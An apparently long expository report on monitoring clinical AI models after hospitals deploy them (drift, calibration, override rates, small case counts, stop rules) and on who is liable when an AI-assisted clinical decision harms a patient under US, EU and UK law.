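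| Calibration | The same as for accuracy | The developer can recalibrate; the hospital can move the threshold if its contract allows |
| Subgroup results | The hospital, which knows patients' ages and other illnesses | The hospital can stop using the score for one group |
| Override rates | The hospital's record system | Clinical managers can change staffing, training or the screen |
| Incident reports | The patient safety office | A review group can assign corrections |

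Monitoring a model's inputs gives the earliest warning of a problem because the hospital doesn't have to wait for patients' diagnoses. *From Algorithm to Bedside* lists changes in coding practice, laboratory equipment, patient demographics and earlier care as reasons a model can degrade. For example, if the laboratory buys a new analyser that reads lactate slightly high, every risk score may rise even though the model has not changed. The laboratory staff know about the analyser but may not know that the model uses lactate, so the hospital needs a list of each model's inputs and someone who reads the laboratory's change notices.

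The two most useful measures of accuracy are probably sensitivity, the share of true cases that trigger an alert, and positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct. There is little agreed guidance on how to track them over time. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, a review of 39 sources, found that a third were opinion papers or narrative reviews and another third were simulations. It found one guideline, which offered limited advice on measures and statistics.

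Accuracy also fluctuates without any lasting decline. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment* describes an AI system for diagnosing COVID-19 whose performance over 19 weeks averaged about 0.70 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 across quarters of that period. A hospital that looked only at the best and worst quarters might have credited or blamed someone for ordinary fluctuation.

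A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match what happens, which they didn't for the 200 patients above. A poorly calibrated model can still rank patients correctly, so a hospital that uses it only to order a waiting list might not be affected. Poor calibration matters much more if a score above 0.8 automatically triggers a blood test. Recalibration, which converts the model's scores into realistic risks, is often fairly simple and doesn't require retraining.

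A system can also stay accurate overall while it deteriorates in one hospital, one generation of devices or one group of patients, as *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* points out. Suppose a model catches 153 of 180 sepsis cases (85%) in patients who are not on dialysis, but only 7 of 20 (35%) in patients who are. Its overall sensitivity is still 80%. The hospital could return dialysis patients to manual screening and keep the model for everyone else, rather than switch it off entirely.

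### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

Managers like override rates because the record system collects them automatically, but it's unclear what rate is normal. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* reviewed 50 studies. Only four reported how often clinicians overrode alerts, and their rates ranged from 12% to 38%. *Engaging Hospital Staff to Identify Levers for Adoption of Clinical Decision Support* cites earlier research in which clinicians ignored or overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. The two ranges don't overlap, presumably because they cover different kinds of alert.

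As with Utah's agreement rate, a low override rate may mean that the outputs are good or that the reviewers aren't paying attention. Suppose clinicians at each of two hospitals review 1,000 draft orders and reject 30, an override rate of 3%. At the first hospital, 30 drafts were wrong, and the clinicians rejected 27 of them along with 3 good ones. At the second, 150 drafts were wrong and the clinicians rejected 30 of them, so 120 wrong orders went through. A dashboard that tracks only the override rate would show no difference between the hospitals, although the second has both a worse system and worse review.

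Changes in the override rate are more informative than its level, which means little without random rechecks of accepted drafts. If the developer releases a faulty update and the share of wrong drafts triples, attentive reviewers will reject noticeably more drafts. If the override rate stays at 3%, reviewers are probably not checking the drafts carefully enough.

### Learning from incident reports

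Incident reports can reveal kinds of harm that nobody thought to measure. Hospitals already hold morbidity and mortality conferences, in which clinicians discuss deaths and complications to learn from them. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) proposes a version for AI failures, run by a standing group with clinical, informatics and patient safety expertise. Each review would end with a short case summary, a classification of the failure, and a corrective action with an owner and a follow-up plan.

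The proposal also makes the group independent of the system's development and of the hospital's relationships with vendors. This seems important because a hospital that has just spent a lot on a product will be tempted to classify every failure as a training problem. In the United States, legal protections for patient safety work may also cover the group's material, which would make staff more willing to speak openly.

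However, reports alone miss too much. A nurse can report an absurd recommendation but is unlikely to report an alert that never came. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) argues that hospitals can't leave quality monitoring to later audits or users' complaints. The team behind that agent, which works inside patients' electronic records, combined controlled experiments with technical monitoring and live feedback from clinicians. They believe they are the first to demonstrate this combination in a single continuous system.

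### When the outcome comes late

A hospital may not know for weeks whether a sepsis alert was right, because staff often settle the final diagnosis after the patient has gone home. In breast screening the wait can be two years. By then the developer may have updated the software several times, so the result applies to a version no longer in use.

The hospital can watch faster signals in the meantime. For example, an analyst can see within a week that the share of patients who trigger an alert has fallen from 6% to 4%. But the cause might be a broken data feed or fewer sick patients, so the drop is a reason to investigate and doesn't measure accuracy. A clinician could also review a random sample of charts within a few days, including patients without an alert. This takes more work but gives the hospital an early estimate of how many cases the system is missing.

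### When treatment prevents the event

A harder problem is that a successful alert looks exactly like a false alarm in the hospital's data. If a model predicts that a ward patient will deteriorate, and a nurse's visit and prompt treatment keep him stable, the data show a predicted deterioration that did not happen.

In an invented example, a model raises alerts for 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without extra help. Another 20 patients deteriorate without an alert.

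| | No response to alerts | Staff prevent 15 events | Staff prevent 25 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with an alert who deteriorate | 40 | 25 | 15 |
| Patients without an alert who deteriorate | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 67% | 56% | 43% |
| Share of alerts that seem correct | 40% | 25% | 15% |

The model performs equally well in all three columns, but it appears to get worse as the nurses' care improves. A hospital that relied on these figures might switch off a system because it was saving lives. If the developer retrained the model on the same records, the model might also learn that patients like these rarely deteriorate and give them lower scores.

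When treatment prevents the outcome an alert predicted, the alert can look like a false alarm. This affects a programme like Kaiser's Advance Alert Monitor, which predicts deterioration, more than a sepsis alert in an emergency department. Sepsis is often already present when the alert appears, so a patient who gets antibiotics early usually still has the diagnosis on her record. If the hospital measures septic shock or death instead, the problem returns, because early treatment can prevent both.

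When checking a model's alerts, a hospital can count emergency treatment as well as deterioration, so that a patient rescued by treatment still counts as a true case. But staff also treat some patients who were never in danger, and false alarms for those patients would then look correct. Withholding a random share of alerts would give a more reliable measure of accuracy, but it is hard to justify because a patient might need one of the withheld alerts. The best time to measure accuracy without alerts influencing care is before launch, when the hospital can run the model without showing staff its output and compare its predictions with what happens under ordinary care.

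### Twenty cases a month

Even with perfect data on outcomes, one hospital may have too few cases to notice a serious fault. If it sees 20 patients with sepsis a month and the model's sensitivity falls from 80% to 65%, the model will detect, on average, 13 of them instead of 16.

If the model catches each case independently with probability *p*, the number it catches among *n* cases typically varies around the average by about √(*np*(1 − *p*)), the standard deviation. For 20 cases at 80% sensitivity, this is √(20 × 0.8 × 0.2), or about 1.8 cases.

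| | 20 cases | 120 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Expected detections at 80% sensitivity | 16 | 96 |
| Expected detections at 65% sensitivity | 13 | 78 |
| Drop | 3 | 18 |
| Standard deviation at 80% sensitivity | 1.8 | 4.4 |
| Drop in standard deviations | 1.7 | 4.1 |

A drop of three detections is within ordinary monthly variation. A system that still had 80% sensitivity would catch 13 or fewer cases in about one month out of 12. If its sensitivity had fallen to 65%, it would still catch 14 or more in about two months out of five, and the counts for those months would not show the decline.

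A fall to 65% is easier to detect with 120 cases than with 20. The expected drop in the number of cases caught is six times as large, but the standard deviation is only about two and a half times as large, because it grows with the square root of the number of cases. If the hospital investigated whenever the model caught 87 or fewer of 120 cases, it would have about a 3% chance of a false alarm and a 97% chance of noticing the fall.

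These figures are optimistic, because real months differ in how sick the patients are and how easy their sepsis is to recognise. The hospital must also find its 20 true cases without relying on the alerts. If doctors test for sepsis mainly when the model alerts them, patients it misses may never be diagnosed, and the model's sensitivity will look better than it is.

### Pooling and the developer's role

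At 20 cases a month, the hospital needs six months to collect 120. During that time the weaker model would miss about 18 more patients than before. Six similar hospitals that pooled their figures would have 120 cases after one month. By then they would have missed about 18 extra patients between them, compared with about 108 if each had waited to find the fault alone.

There is a strong argument for giving the developer a continuing role in monitoring, because it usually knows every hospital that uses the model and which version each one runs. A hospital may not know who the other customers are. But the developer doesn't have the diagnoses, so each hospital would have to send it a monthly count of confirmed cases and of how many had triggered an alert, broken down by software version. Counts raise fewer privacy problems than patient records, although counts for very small subgroups need some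 care.

Pooling works for faults that all the hospitals share, such as a bad update, but it can hide local ones. If sensitivity falls to 65% at only one of the six hospitals, the expected total drops from 96 to 93, less than one standard deviation. So each hospital still has to monitor its own inputs and review its own missed cases. The developer could also help by comparing each hospital with the others over a longer period.

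A developer that monitors its own product has a conflict of interest, because the results could show that the product has become worse. Hospitals could require in their contracts that the developer send every customer the pooled results, including those from months when the product performed poorly. An independent registry would be better, but it would need funding.

### Who may stop the system

Monitoring achieves little unless someone has the authority to stop the tool and knows when to do so. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends that a hospital name a clinical owner for each tool and decide before launch what would count as a problem, such as worse calibration, unacceptable gaps between subgroups, more false positives or important missed cases. Deciding this early matters because people judge a threshold more objectively before their own system has crossed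 it.

Hospitals seem to neglect monitoring after launch. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* retrospectively applied a readiness checklist, still in development for NHS providers, to two AI deployments. At launch, procurement and information governance were more complete than monitoring and stop rules, local validation, and staff readiness. The sample is very small, and the researchers didn't formally test whether different assessors would give the same scores. Still, the pattern is believable, because hospitals have to complete procurement paperwork to buy software but can run it for years without a stop rule.

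For the sepsis model, the rules might look like this. The entries are invented.

| Trigger | Action | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Scores stop updating | Switch off the display, tell the wards and screen manually | Senior doctor on shift |
| 12 or fewer of 20 cases caught in a month | Review the charts of missed patients within a week | Clinical owner |
| 87 or fewer of the last 120 cases caught | Investigate with the developer; restrict or suspend use if the fault is real | Clinical owner, with the oversight committee |
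| One death linked to a wrong output | Review within two days; suspend the affected use meanwhile | Patient safety lead |

The senior doctor can act alone on the first trigger because stale scores are dangerous and no committee is available at night. Restarting the system should be harder than stopping it. The person who suspended it may be under pressure to bring it back, so someone else should confirm that the fault is gone.

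Switching the system off can also harm patients if nurses no longer screen by hand. A hospital that has formal authority to switch it off but no working fallback will probably hesitate to use that authority. It should therefore practise switching the system off, much as it practises for a power cut.

### What hospitals do in practice

The best-known failure in this area is a sepsis model that many American hospitals adopted from Epic, a large supplier of electronic patient records. Researchers exposed the failure in an external validation study published in 2021 by comparing the model's scores with patients' diagnoses, as monitoring requires. The model had missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, according to Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026). It also produced many irrelevant alerts.

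The model was decision-support software without FDA clearance, so only the hospitals' own governance applied. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) includes it among several documented cases of an "accountability vacuum", in which nobody has clearly assigned responsibilities or ensured that people carry them out.

Epic revised the model in 2022 and began advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before use, so the 67% figure shouldn't be taken as an estimate for current versions. Local training is a sensible response to poor results at a new site, but it makes pooling results across hospitals harder. If every hospital runs a slightly different model, the others can learn much less from a fall in sensitivity at one of them.

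American hospitals test predictive AI more than they used to. The federal office for health information technology (ASTP, 2025) reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. The table covers hospitals that used it. The figures for any models come from Healthcare Dive's summary of the federal report, and those for all or most models come from *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*.

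| Hospitals that evaluated their models | Any models, 2024 | All or most models, 2023 | All or most models, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| For accuracy | 82% | 62.6% | 70.7% |
| For bias | 74% | 45% | 56.9% |
| After launch | 79% | No figure | 58.1% |

Like the other figures in its column, the 58.1% appears to count hospitals that monitored "all or most" of their models. If so, about two in five hospitals with predictive AI left a substantial share of their models unmonitored. The figures are also self-reported. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* explains that the survey asked what proportion of models hospitals had evaluated with their own data, so a hospital could give the same answer whether it checked once after launch or every week.

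*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for continued clinician oversight after launch. Yesil doesn't identify the review, so the finding needs confirmation. The conclusion that oversight "vanishes" also goes too far, because the studies may have left out oversight arrangements that existed.

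The claim and the survey could both be right. An IT department may measure a model's accuracy every month without giving the clinicians who use it a regular way to report what they see. Hospitals may also monitor what is easiest to count. The paper on the agent in patients' records describes Afshar and colleagues' trial of AI note-taking, which covered 20 clinicians and 8,527 encounters. The researchers measured documentation time and burnout but not whether the notes were accurate or complete.

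### The chief health AI officer and the central team

In 2024, three-quarters of hospitals told ASTP that multiple entities were accountable for evaluating predictive AI. Some large health systems have responded by appointing a chief health AI officer, an executive who answers for AI across the organisation. The duties vary, but this person typically leads the committee that approves new systems, and also oversees a central team that tests them on local data, tracks their versions and monitors their performance.

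*Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* (Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues, 2026) explains why departments shouldn't monitor AI separately. Hospitals have traditionally let each department choose its own technology, because surgeons know best what surgeons need. If they buy AI in the same way, nobody sees the risks across the whole organisation. For example, a change in how the laboratory codes its results might disrupt a sepsis model, a kidney model and a discharge model in the same week. Each department would investigate its own model, but a central team could see that the faults had the same cause.

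If the AI officer is also responsible for getting AI adopted, their success may depend on how many systems are in use, which makes them poorly placed to switch one off. The incident review group should therefore report to the patient safety department, and each tool's clinical owner should be able to suspend the tool without the AI officer's permission.

### Small hospitals

The main objection to this monitoring is that most hospitals can't afford it. Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen, in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, write that continuous monitoring may be one of the most expensive parts of the Joint Commission's guidance. They also note that nearly two-thirds of American hospitals have fewer than 100 beds. These hospitals are more likely to buy a standard product and trust the vendor's assurances, and their staff may not be able to carry out an independent bias audit.

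Small hospitals also see too few cases to monitor a model easily, and money won't solve that. A hospital with five sepsis cases a month would need two years to collect 120, so even with an excellent analyst it might not know whether its model had deteriorated.

Palmieri and colleagues reply that thousands of hospitals shouldn't each do the same work. A hospital can rely on a state licence instead of assessing every new doctor's competence from scratch, but no equivalent agency licenses AI. The Coalition for Health AI has proposed a network of private laboratories to vet algorithms. The Biden administration agreed with the idea, but the Trump administration opposes it because of concerns that an industry-heavy coalition could entrench dominant vendors and act as an unofficial regulator. The FDA could vet algorithms instead, but it would need a much larger budget.

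Central testing should cover most of the work, but it can't detect a broken data feed or a slow laboratory at one hospital. Small hospitals would still have to check their inputs, report incidents, send in their monthly counts and keep someone on duty who can switch the system off. Those tasks require a few hours a month and a clear protocol, but not a data science department.

Many small hospitals could also share a team with larger ones in the same health system. In the adoption study, hospitals that belong to a system were 27 percentage points more likely to use machine learning in their records, so many small hospitals with AI can probably get help within their system. Independent rural hospitals are in a harder position. Only half of critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly remote, used predictive AI in 2024, compared with 80% of others. An independent rural hospital may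 be safer waiting until a developer offers pooled monitoring as part of the product than running a model that nobody is watching.

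## Liability when an AI-assisted decision harms a patient

A sepsis model that starts to miss more cases may harm a patient before monitoring detects the change. The patient or the family will ask who was responsible. "Responsible" can mean at least four different things, and people arguing about clinical AI often switch between them.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

Suppose a developer raises a sepsis model's alert threshold overnight, as in the earlier example. The next morning a man arrives whose score is just below the new threshold. No alert appears, and the nurses no longer screen by hand. A busy doctor diagnoses flu and sends him home. He dies of sepsis two days later.

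Everyone whose act or omission affected the outcome is causally responsible for it. In this case, that probably includes the developer, the managers who let manual screening lapse, and the doctor. Professional accountability is the duty to explain one's conduct to an employer, a licensing board or the patient's family. The doctor has this duty even if she did nothing wrong. Legal liability is an obligation to pay compensation, under rules that vary by country. Blame is the judgement that someone acted badly and deserves criticism.

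Liability, causation and blame often fall on different parties. A hospital generally has to pay for an employee's negligence even if its managers did nothing wrong, so it can be liable without being to blame. The developer's new threshold may have contributed to the death and still have been a reasonable choice. The doctor is the easiest person to blame because her name is on the discharge note, while nobody outside the IT department knows who failed to pass on the developer's message.

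The claim that "the clinician remains responsible" is hard to dispute if it means that she must explain her decision, but much stronger if it means that she or her insurer should pay for every error she failed to catch.

### The case against the person who signed

The argument for holding the signing clinician liable has three premises:

1. She made the decision.
2. She could have decided otherwise.
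3. She had grounds to judge whether the AI output was right.

If all three hold, the harm seems to result from her own choice, and it seems fair for her to answer for it. The thyroid case described earlier, in which the doctor sees a harmless cyst and the AI tool flags a suspected cancer, is a good test. She has examined the nodule by ultrasound herself, so she has more evidence than most reviewers do.

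The clinician decides whether to order a biopsy, but she didn't choose the tool or set the threshold at which it flags a nodule, and she may have had no say in whether it was used on her patients. The first premise is therefore true of the biopsy decision but not of much that led up to it.

Toro-Tobon and colleagues point out that accepting an AI's flag risks unnecessary care for the patient, while overriding it risks a lawsuit against the doctor. A missed cancer is much more likely to lead to a lawsuit than a biopsy that turns out negative, so a doctor who mainly wanted to stay out of court would accept nearly every flag.

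The third premise is the weakest. Her training and the ultrasound give her grounds to judge the nodule, but to judge whether to trust the flag, she needs to know how often the tool's flags are right on nodules she thinks are benign. That depends on how often she is wrong. Suppose the tool flags 90% of cancers and 20% of benign nodules, and its errors are unrelated to hers. These invented figures show what would happen with 1,000 nodules she considers benign.

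| | She is wrong about 1 in 100 | She is wrong about 1 in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers among the 1,000 | 10 | 50 |
| Cancers the tool flags | 9 | 45 |
| Harmless nodules the tool flags | 198 | 190 |
| Chance that a flagged nodule is cancer | 4% | 19% |

A biopsy is much easier to justify at 19% than at 4%. The developer's accuracy figures are the same in both columns, and few doctors know their own error rate well enough to say which column applies to them.

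Lawsuits also give a distorted picture of her judgement. In the first column, overriding the tool would be right for 198 of the 207 flagged nodules. Those 198 patients would have no reason to sue her for it, so a court would hear about only some of the other nine.

On this evidence, the clinician should answer for the quality of her examination, whether she considered the tool's flag, and the reasons she recorded. The argument doesn't justify making her answer for the tool's error rate.

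### Crumple zones and gaps

Elish, the anthropologist who studied Sepsis Watch, calls the result of ignoring this distinction a "moral crumple zone". *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the human in an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. When the system fails, a person with limited control absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her examples is the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, when the autopilot disconnected and the pilots suddenly had to fly the aircraft themselves.

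The thyroid specialist is only partly in this position, because she has a real opportunity to judge the nodule for herself. A doctor who signs a stack of drafts between appointments is much closer to it. KevinMD's *clinical ai liability lands on you not the vendor* (2026), an opinion piece by a former independent medical examiner in Texas, argues that clinicians take on a reviewer's liability even when they have to sign without the time, records or authority for a proper review.

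The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning systems can create a responsibility gap. We normally hold people responsible for what they could foresee and control, but a learning system may behave in ways that its developer couldn't predict and its user couldn't prevent. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues, 2026) describes the gap as appearing when clinicians rely on opaque algorithms they can't verify, which makes it unclear whether the clinician or the developer is responsible.

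The two problems can make each other worse, because when responsibility is unclear, people look for someone to hold responsible, and the clinician is nearest. Omeljančiuk and colleagues argue that an AI system can't bear that responsibility because it isn't a moral agent, so the clinician must keep authority over clinical decisions. They also think it would be a professional failure for a clinician to refuse, without justification, to use a tool with proven benefits.

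Developers and hospital managers are moral agents too, so the clinician need not bear all the responsibility that the software can't. The gap in responsibility is also narrower than it first seems. Even if nobody can predict that a model will misread a particular scan, the developer can measure how often it misreads similar scans, and the hospital can decide whether that rate is acceptable.

### Why patients might want one person to answer

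There is a serious case for a single, identifiable decision-maker. A patient worried about a biopsy needs to know whom to ask, and a doctor who expects to answer for a decision has a reason to look carefully. If responsibility is spread over a developer, a committee and three departments, each can assume that another checked. *AI liability*, an opinion article in Becker's Hospital Review, proposes that a clinician should remain the final decision-maker for diagnosis and treatment, with review in proportion to the risk. But it also argues that developers and health systems should share the liability.

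Doctors already answer for decisions based on tests they didn't design. An endocrinologist may not understand every step of the chemistry behind a thyroid hormone test, but that doesn't excuse her for ignoring an alarming result.

The comparison with a laboratory is a good one, but it supports dividing liability. A laboratory has its own quality controls and staff who answer for its results. If it mixes up two blood samples, the doctor isn't normally liable for acting on a plausible result. She is liable if she orders the wrong test, misreads the result or ignores an obvious conflict with the patient in front of her. Liability could be divided in the same way for an AI tool with published error rates, local testing and someone responsible for its performance. One speaker at a panel reported in Medical Economics' *ama panel calls for transparency federal oversight to address rapid ai expansion*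 said that physicians are ultimately responsible for patients' outcomes and that developers must therefore disclose what their tools can and can't do.

### Three kinds of claim in the United States

A patient in the United States can bring a malpractice claim against the clinician, a product liability claim against the developer, a negligence claim against the hospital, or a combination of these.

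To prove malpractice, a patient has to show that the clinician owed a duty of care, fell below the standard of care and thereby caused an injury. Hashimoto and colleagues describe the standard as roughly the skill and care of a reasonably competent practitioner in the same specialty in similar circumstances. They note that it is unclear how this applies when a surgeon follows a flawed AI recommendation or ignores a better one. At present, a doctor who does what her colleagues would have done without AI has a fairly good defence. That defence will weaken if using AI becomes normal practice, because ignoring it will then look like a departure from the standard.

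A developer may be liable for a defective design or a failure to warn, but patients face several obstacles to such claims. American courts have often been reluctant to treat software by itself as a product. Full FDA premarket approval can block many claims under state law, although most AI devices reach the market by a lighter route that gives developers less protection. Under the learned intermediary rule, a manufacturer can meet its duty to warn by warning the physician instead of the patient. This rule makes sense for a drug with a clear list of side effects, but it could let an AI developer rely on a warning in a manual that the treating doctor has never seen.

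A hospital can be liable for its employees' negligence and for its own, which might include buying a tool without testing it locally, failing to train staff, or leaving the tool running after monitoring has revealed a fault. California is moving further in this direction. Pitts and Hennessy (2026) write in *What To Expect From Calif.'s Incoming Health AI Laws* that the state's new laws in practice make hospitals and clinics, not only developers, answer for how AI behaves at the bedside.

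### How mock jurors treat disagreement with AI

Jurors decide many American malpractice cases, so their instincts about AI matter. *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025) tested those instincts in 1,334 American adults. Each participant read about a patient suing a radiologist for missing either a brain bleed (652 participants) or lung cancer (682).

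The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. In one, the radiologist used no AI. In another, the AI also missed the abnormality, and in a third, the AI found it. In the remaining two, participants were also told an error rate, either that the AI was wrong in 1% of the cases it called normal or in half of the cases it called abnormal. The table shows how many participants sided with the patient.

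| Version | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it; 1% error rate given | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it; 50% error rate given | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. When the AI had found the abnormality, support for the patient was 17 points higher than without AI in the brain bleed case and 14 points higher in the cancer case. When the AI had also missed it, support for the patient was only about six and two points lower than without AI, respectively. So an AI tool that gives a result for every scan may increase a radiologist's overall exposure to lawsuits, even if it makes her more accurate.

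Telling participants that half of the AI's positive findings were false removed the extra risk in the brain bleed case. In the cancer case, the reduction was small and not statistically significant. A hospital should still record a tool's local error rates for each software version, because a radiologist who has to defend an override three years later will otherwise struggle to find them.

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a physician who had accepted or rejected AI treatment advice before a patient came to harm. When the AI recommended standard care, accepting the advice made the physician seem more reasonable than rejecting it. When the AI recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice in favour of standard care did not similarly make the physician seem more reasonable.

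Both experiments used short written cases. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and then argue with one another for hours, which might weaken or strengthen these effects. But lawyers settle most claims before trial, partly by guessing what a jury would do, so even a modest bias against doctors who override AI could influence how doctors act in the clinic.

### Contracts that move the loss

A court's division of liability isn't necessarily the final one. Under an indemnification clause, one party to a contract promises to cover another's losses. Suppose a court awards a patient $1 million and holds the developer 60% responsible, the hospital 30% and its employed doctor 10%. The hospital pays the doctor's share. If the hospital has also agreed to indemnify the developer, the money ends up like this:

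| | Court's division | After the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | $600,000 | $0 |
| Hospital, including its doctor | $400,000 | $1,000,000 |

The patient should receive the same amount if the hospital can pay. But the developer, the only party able to retrain the model, has lost most of its financial reason to do so.

Developers have some reasonable arguments against covering every loss. They can't see whether a hospital trains its staff, uses the tool on the right patients or responds to alerts. A developer that promised such cover would in effect insure the medical care of each hospital that bought its software. *AI Service Agreements in Health Care*, by the American law firm ArentFox Schiff, advises that vendors may resist broad indemnity and that clauses should deal expressly with claims about algorithmic bias.

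These arguments justify limiting what the developer promises, but not a clause that makes the hospital pay for a defect in the model. A fairer contract would have each side cover losses caused by what it controls. Some developers, including the maker of the retinopathy test, already accept liability for their software's performance when clinics use it as intended. Others rely on disclaimers in their terms of service. KevinMD warns that a disclaimer can hurt the clinician, because she has agreed in writing that the judgement was hers alone.

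### The American Medical Association's proposal

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest physicians' organisation in the United States, published an issue brief on liability on 29 October 2026 that assigns distinct responsibilities to physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy clinical AI. The AMA objects to making physicians the last safeguard against faulty tools because physicians have little control over how developers build the tools or how hospitals deploy them, according to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026). *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA also criticises vendors' indemnification clauses in the brief.

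The AMA had set out a similar principle two weeks earlier in a framework for AI that performs clinical functions. According to Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, it assigns accountability by each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. The table applies that test to some possible failures of the thyroid tool. The entries are illustrative and don't come from the AMA.

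| Failure | Who could best have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The developer trained the model on too few patients with a rare cancer | Developer |
| The developer knew about a weakness and didn't disclose it | Developer |
| The hospital connected an ultrasound machine that the developer hadn't tested | Deploying organisation |
| The hospital gave doctors thirty seconds to review each flag | Deploying organisation |
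| The doctor dismissed the flag without looking at the images | Clinician |

The test works well when one party clearly had control. It is harder to apply when two failures combine, such as when a poorly designed tool misleads a doctor who was also careless. The AMA represents doctors, one of the three parties, and a developers' association would presumably assign some of the liability differently.

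On 9 November the AMA's House of Delegates went further and adopted a policy of seeking laws to protect physicians who choose not to use an AI tool or who decline its recommendation, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. If a defective clinical AI product harms a patient, the policy would make the vendor, manufacturer or distributor liable instead of the physician. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report in *Docs want legal shield from AI errors* that the AMA wants both federal and state legislation.

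This would relieve the thyroid specialist of her worst dilemma and might reduce unnecessary biopsies. But protecting every refusal is too broad. It would also cover a doctor who silences a correct sepsis alert without seeing the patient, and there is little reason to shield her from a lawsuit. The law could instead protect a clinician who examined the patient, considered the output and recorded a reason for rejecting it. That would also encourage the kind of review hospitals want.

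The policy's section on defective products does not settle the harder case in which a tool harms a patient despite working as its developer promised. The retinopathy software described earlier, for example, misses about one case in eight, which may be within the accuracy its developer promised. If the clinic also used the software correctly, there may be neither a defect nor negligence, and a patient whose disease it missed may get no compensation.

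### Strict liability in the European Union

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, makes it easier to sue developers. It expressly treats software as a product, including software that runs on the developer's own servers. Liability is strict, so the patient must prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them, but not that anybody was careless. Cognizant notes that companies that embed AI in medical devices count as manufacturers under the directive.

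Several of its rules address the problems of clinical AI. A court can order a developer to disclose evidence, and if the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that it is likely. A developer can remain liable for faults that its updates introduce after sale, and it can't use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured patient.

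The most important rule for the argument about clinicians may be that a third party's mistake doesn't reduce the developer's liability to the patient. If a defective tool misses a tumour and the radiologist misses it too, the developer can't reduce the patient's claim by blaming the radiologist. It may still be able to recover part of the compensation from the radiologist or the hospital under national law.

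The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and the old rules continue to apply to products sold before then. Member states had until that date to write the directive into national law. Patients generally can't rely on an EU directive directly against a private company, so those in a country that is late may have to wait for the new rights.

The patient still has to prove that the product was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. One missed cancer isn't enough to prove this. The patient would have a stronger claim if the tool performed worse than the developer's documents stated, or if it failed for a whole group of patients without a warning. The directive also leaves most claims against clinicians and hospitals to national negligence law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive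 on fault-based claims involving AI but withdrew it in 2025.

A 2025 survey by the World Health Organization's European office, which covers many countries outside the EU, found that fewer than one in ten countries had liability standards for AI errors, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

### The gap in England and Wales

England and Wales have no equivalent of the new directive. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability for defective products, but *Doctors, Bots And The Buck* (Phillips, 2026) explains that stand-alone software has been held to fall outside it. A taskforce of UK legal experts thinks the Act would cover AI built into a physical product, such as a smart fridge. A scanner with built-in AI might therefore be treated differently from the same model running on a hospital computer, a distinction that makes little sense to an injured patient. The Law Commission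 plans to review this area of law.

Medical Protection, an organisation that supports doctors in legal disputes, wants reform. It warns that clinicians could be accused of negligence if they reject an appropriate AI output. If they follow a bad one, they could become a "liability sink", taking the blame for the system's error. The financial risk is smaller in NHS hospitals, where the trust normally pays compensation for its employees' negligence, but doctors there can still be investigated by their professional regulator.

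Phillips also reports the taskforce's argument for negligence law, that it can adapt to the facts of each case. A court can ask who owed the patient a duty, what standard applied and whether a breach caused the harm. This flexibility is valuable when several parties contributed to the harm, but less helpful to a patient who has to pay experts to reconstruct what a model did years earlier, before it was updated.

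### The patient's right to an explanation

A patient needs to find out what happened before suing anyone, and the human oversight meant to protect her may make this harder by weakening her claim to an explanation. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people from significant decisions "based solely on automated processing", with safeguards that include information about the logic involved. But Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, points out that most clinical AI falls outside Article 22 because a clinician formally makes the decision.

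If the clinician examined the evidence and made the decision, the patient loses little, because the clinician can explain the reasons. If the clinician merely approved the software's output, the law might still treat the decision as human. This is troubling because the only person the patient can question doesn't know why the software flagged the scan.

In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if the organisation that receives it relies on it heavily. A patient could argue that the same principle covers a risk score that her hospital follows almost automatically. To do so, she would need the hospital's records of how often its clinicians departed from the score.

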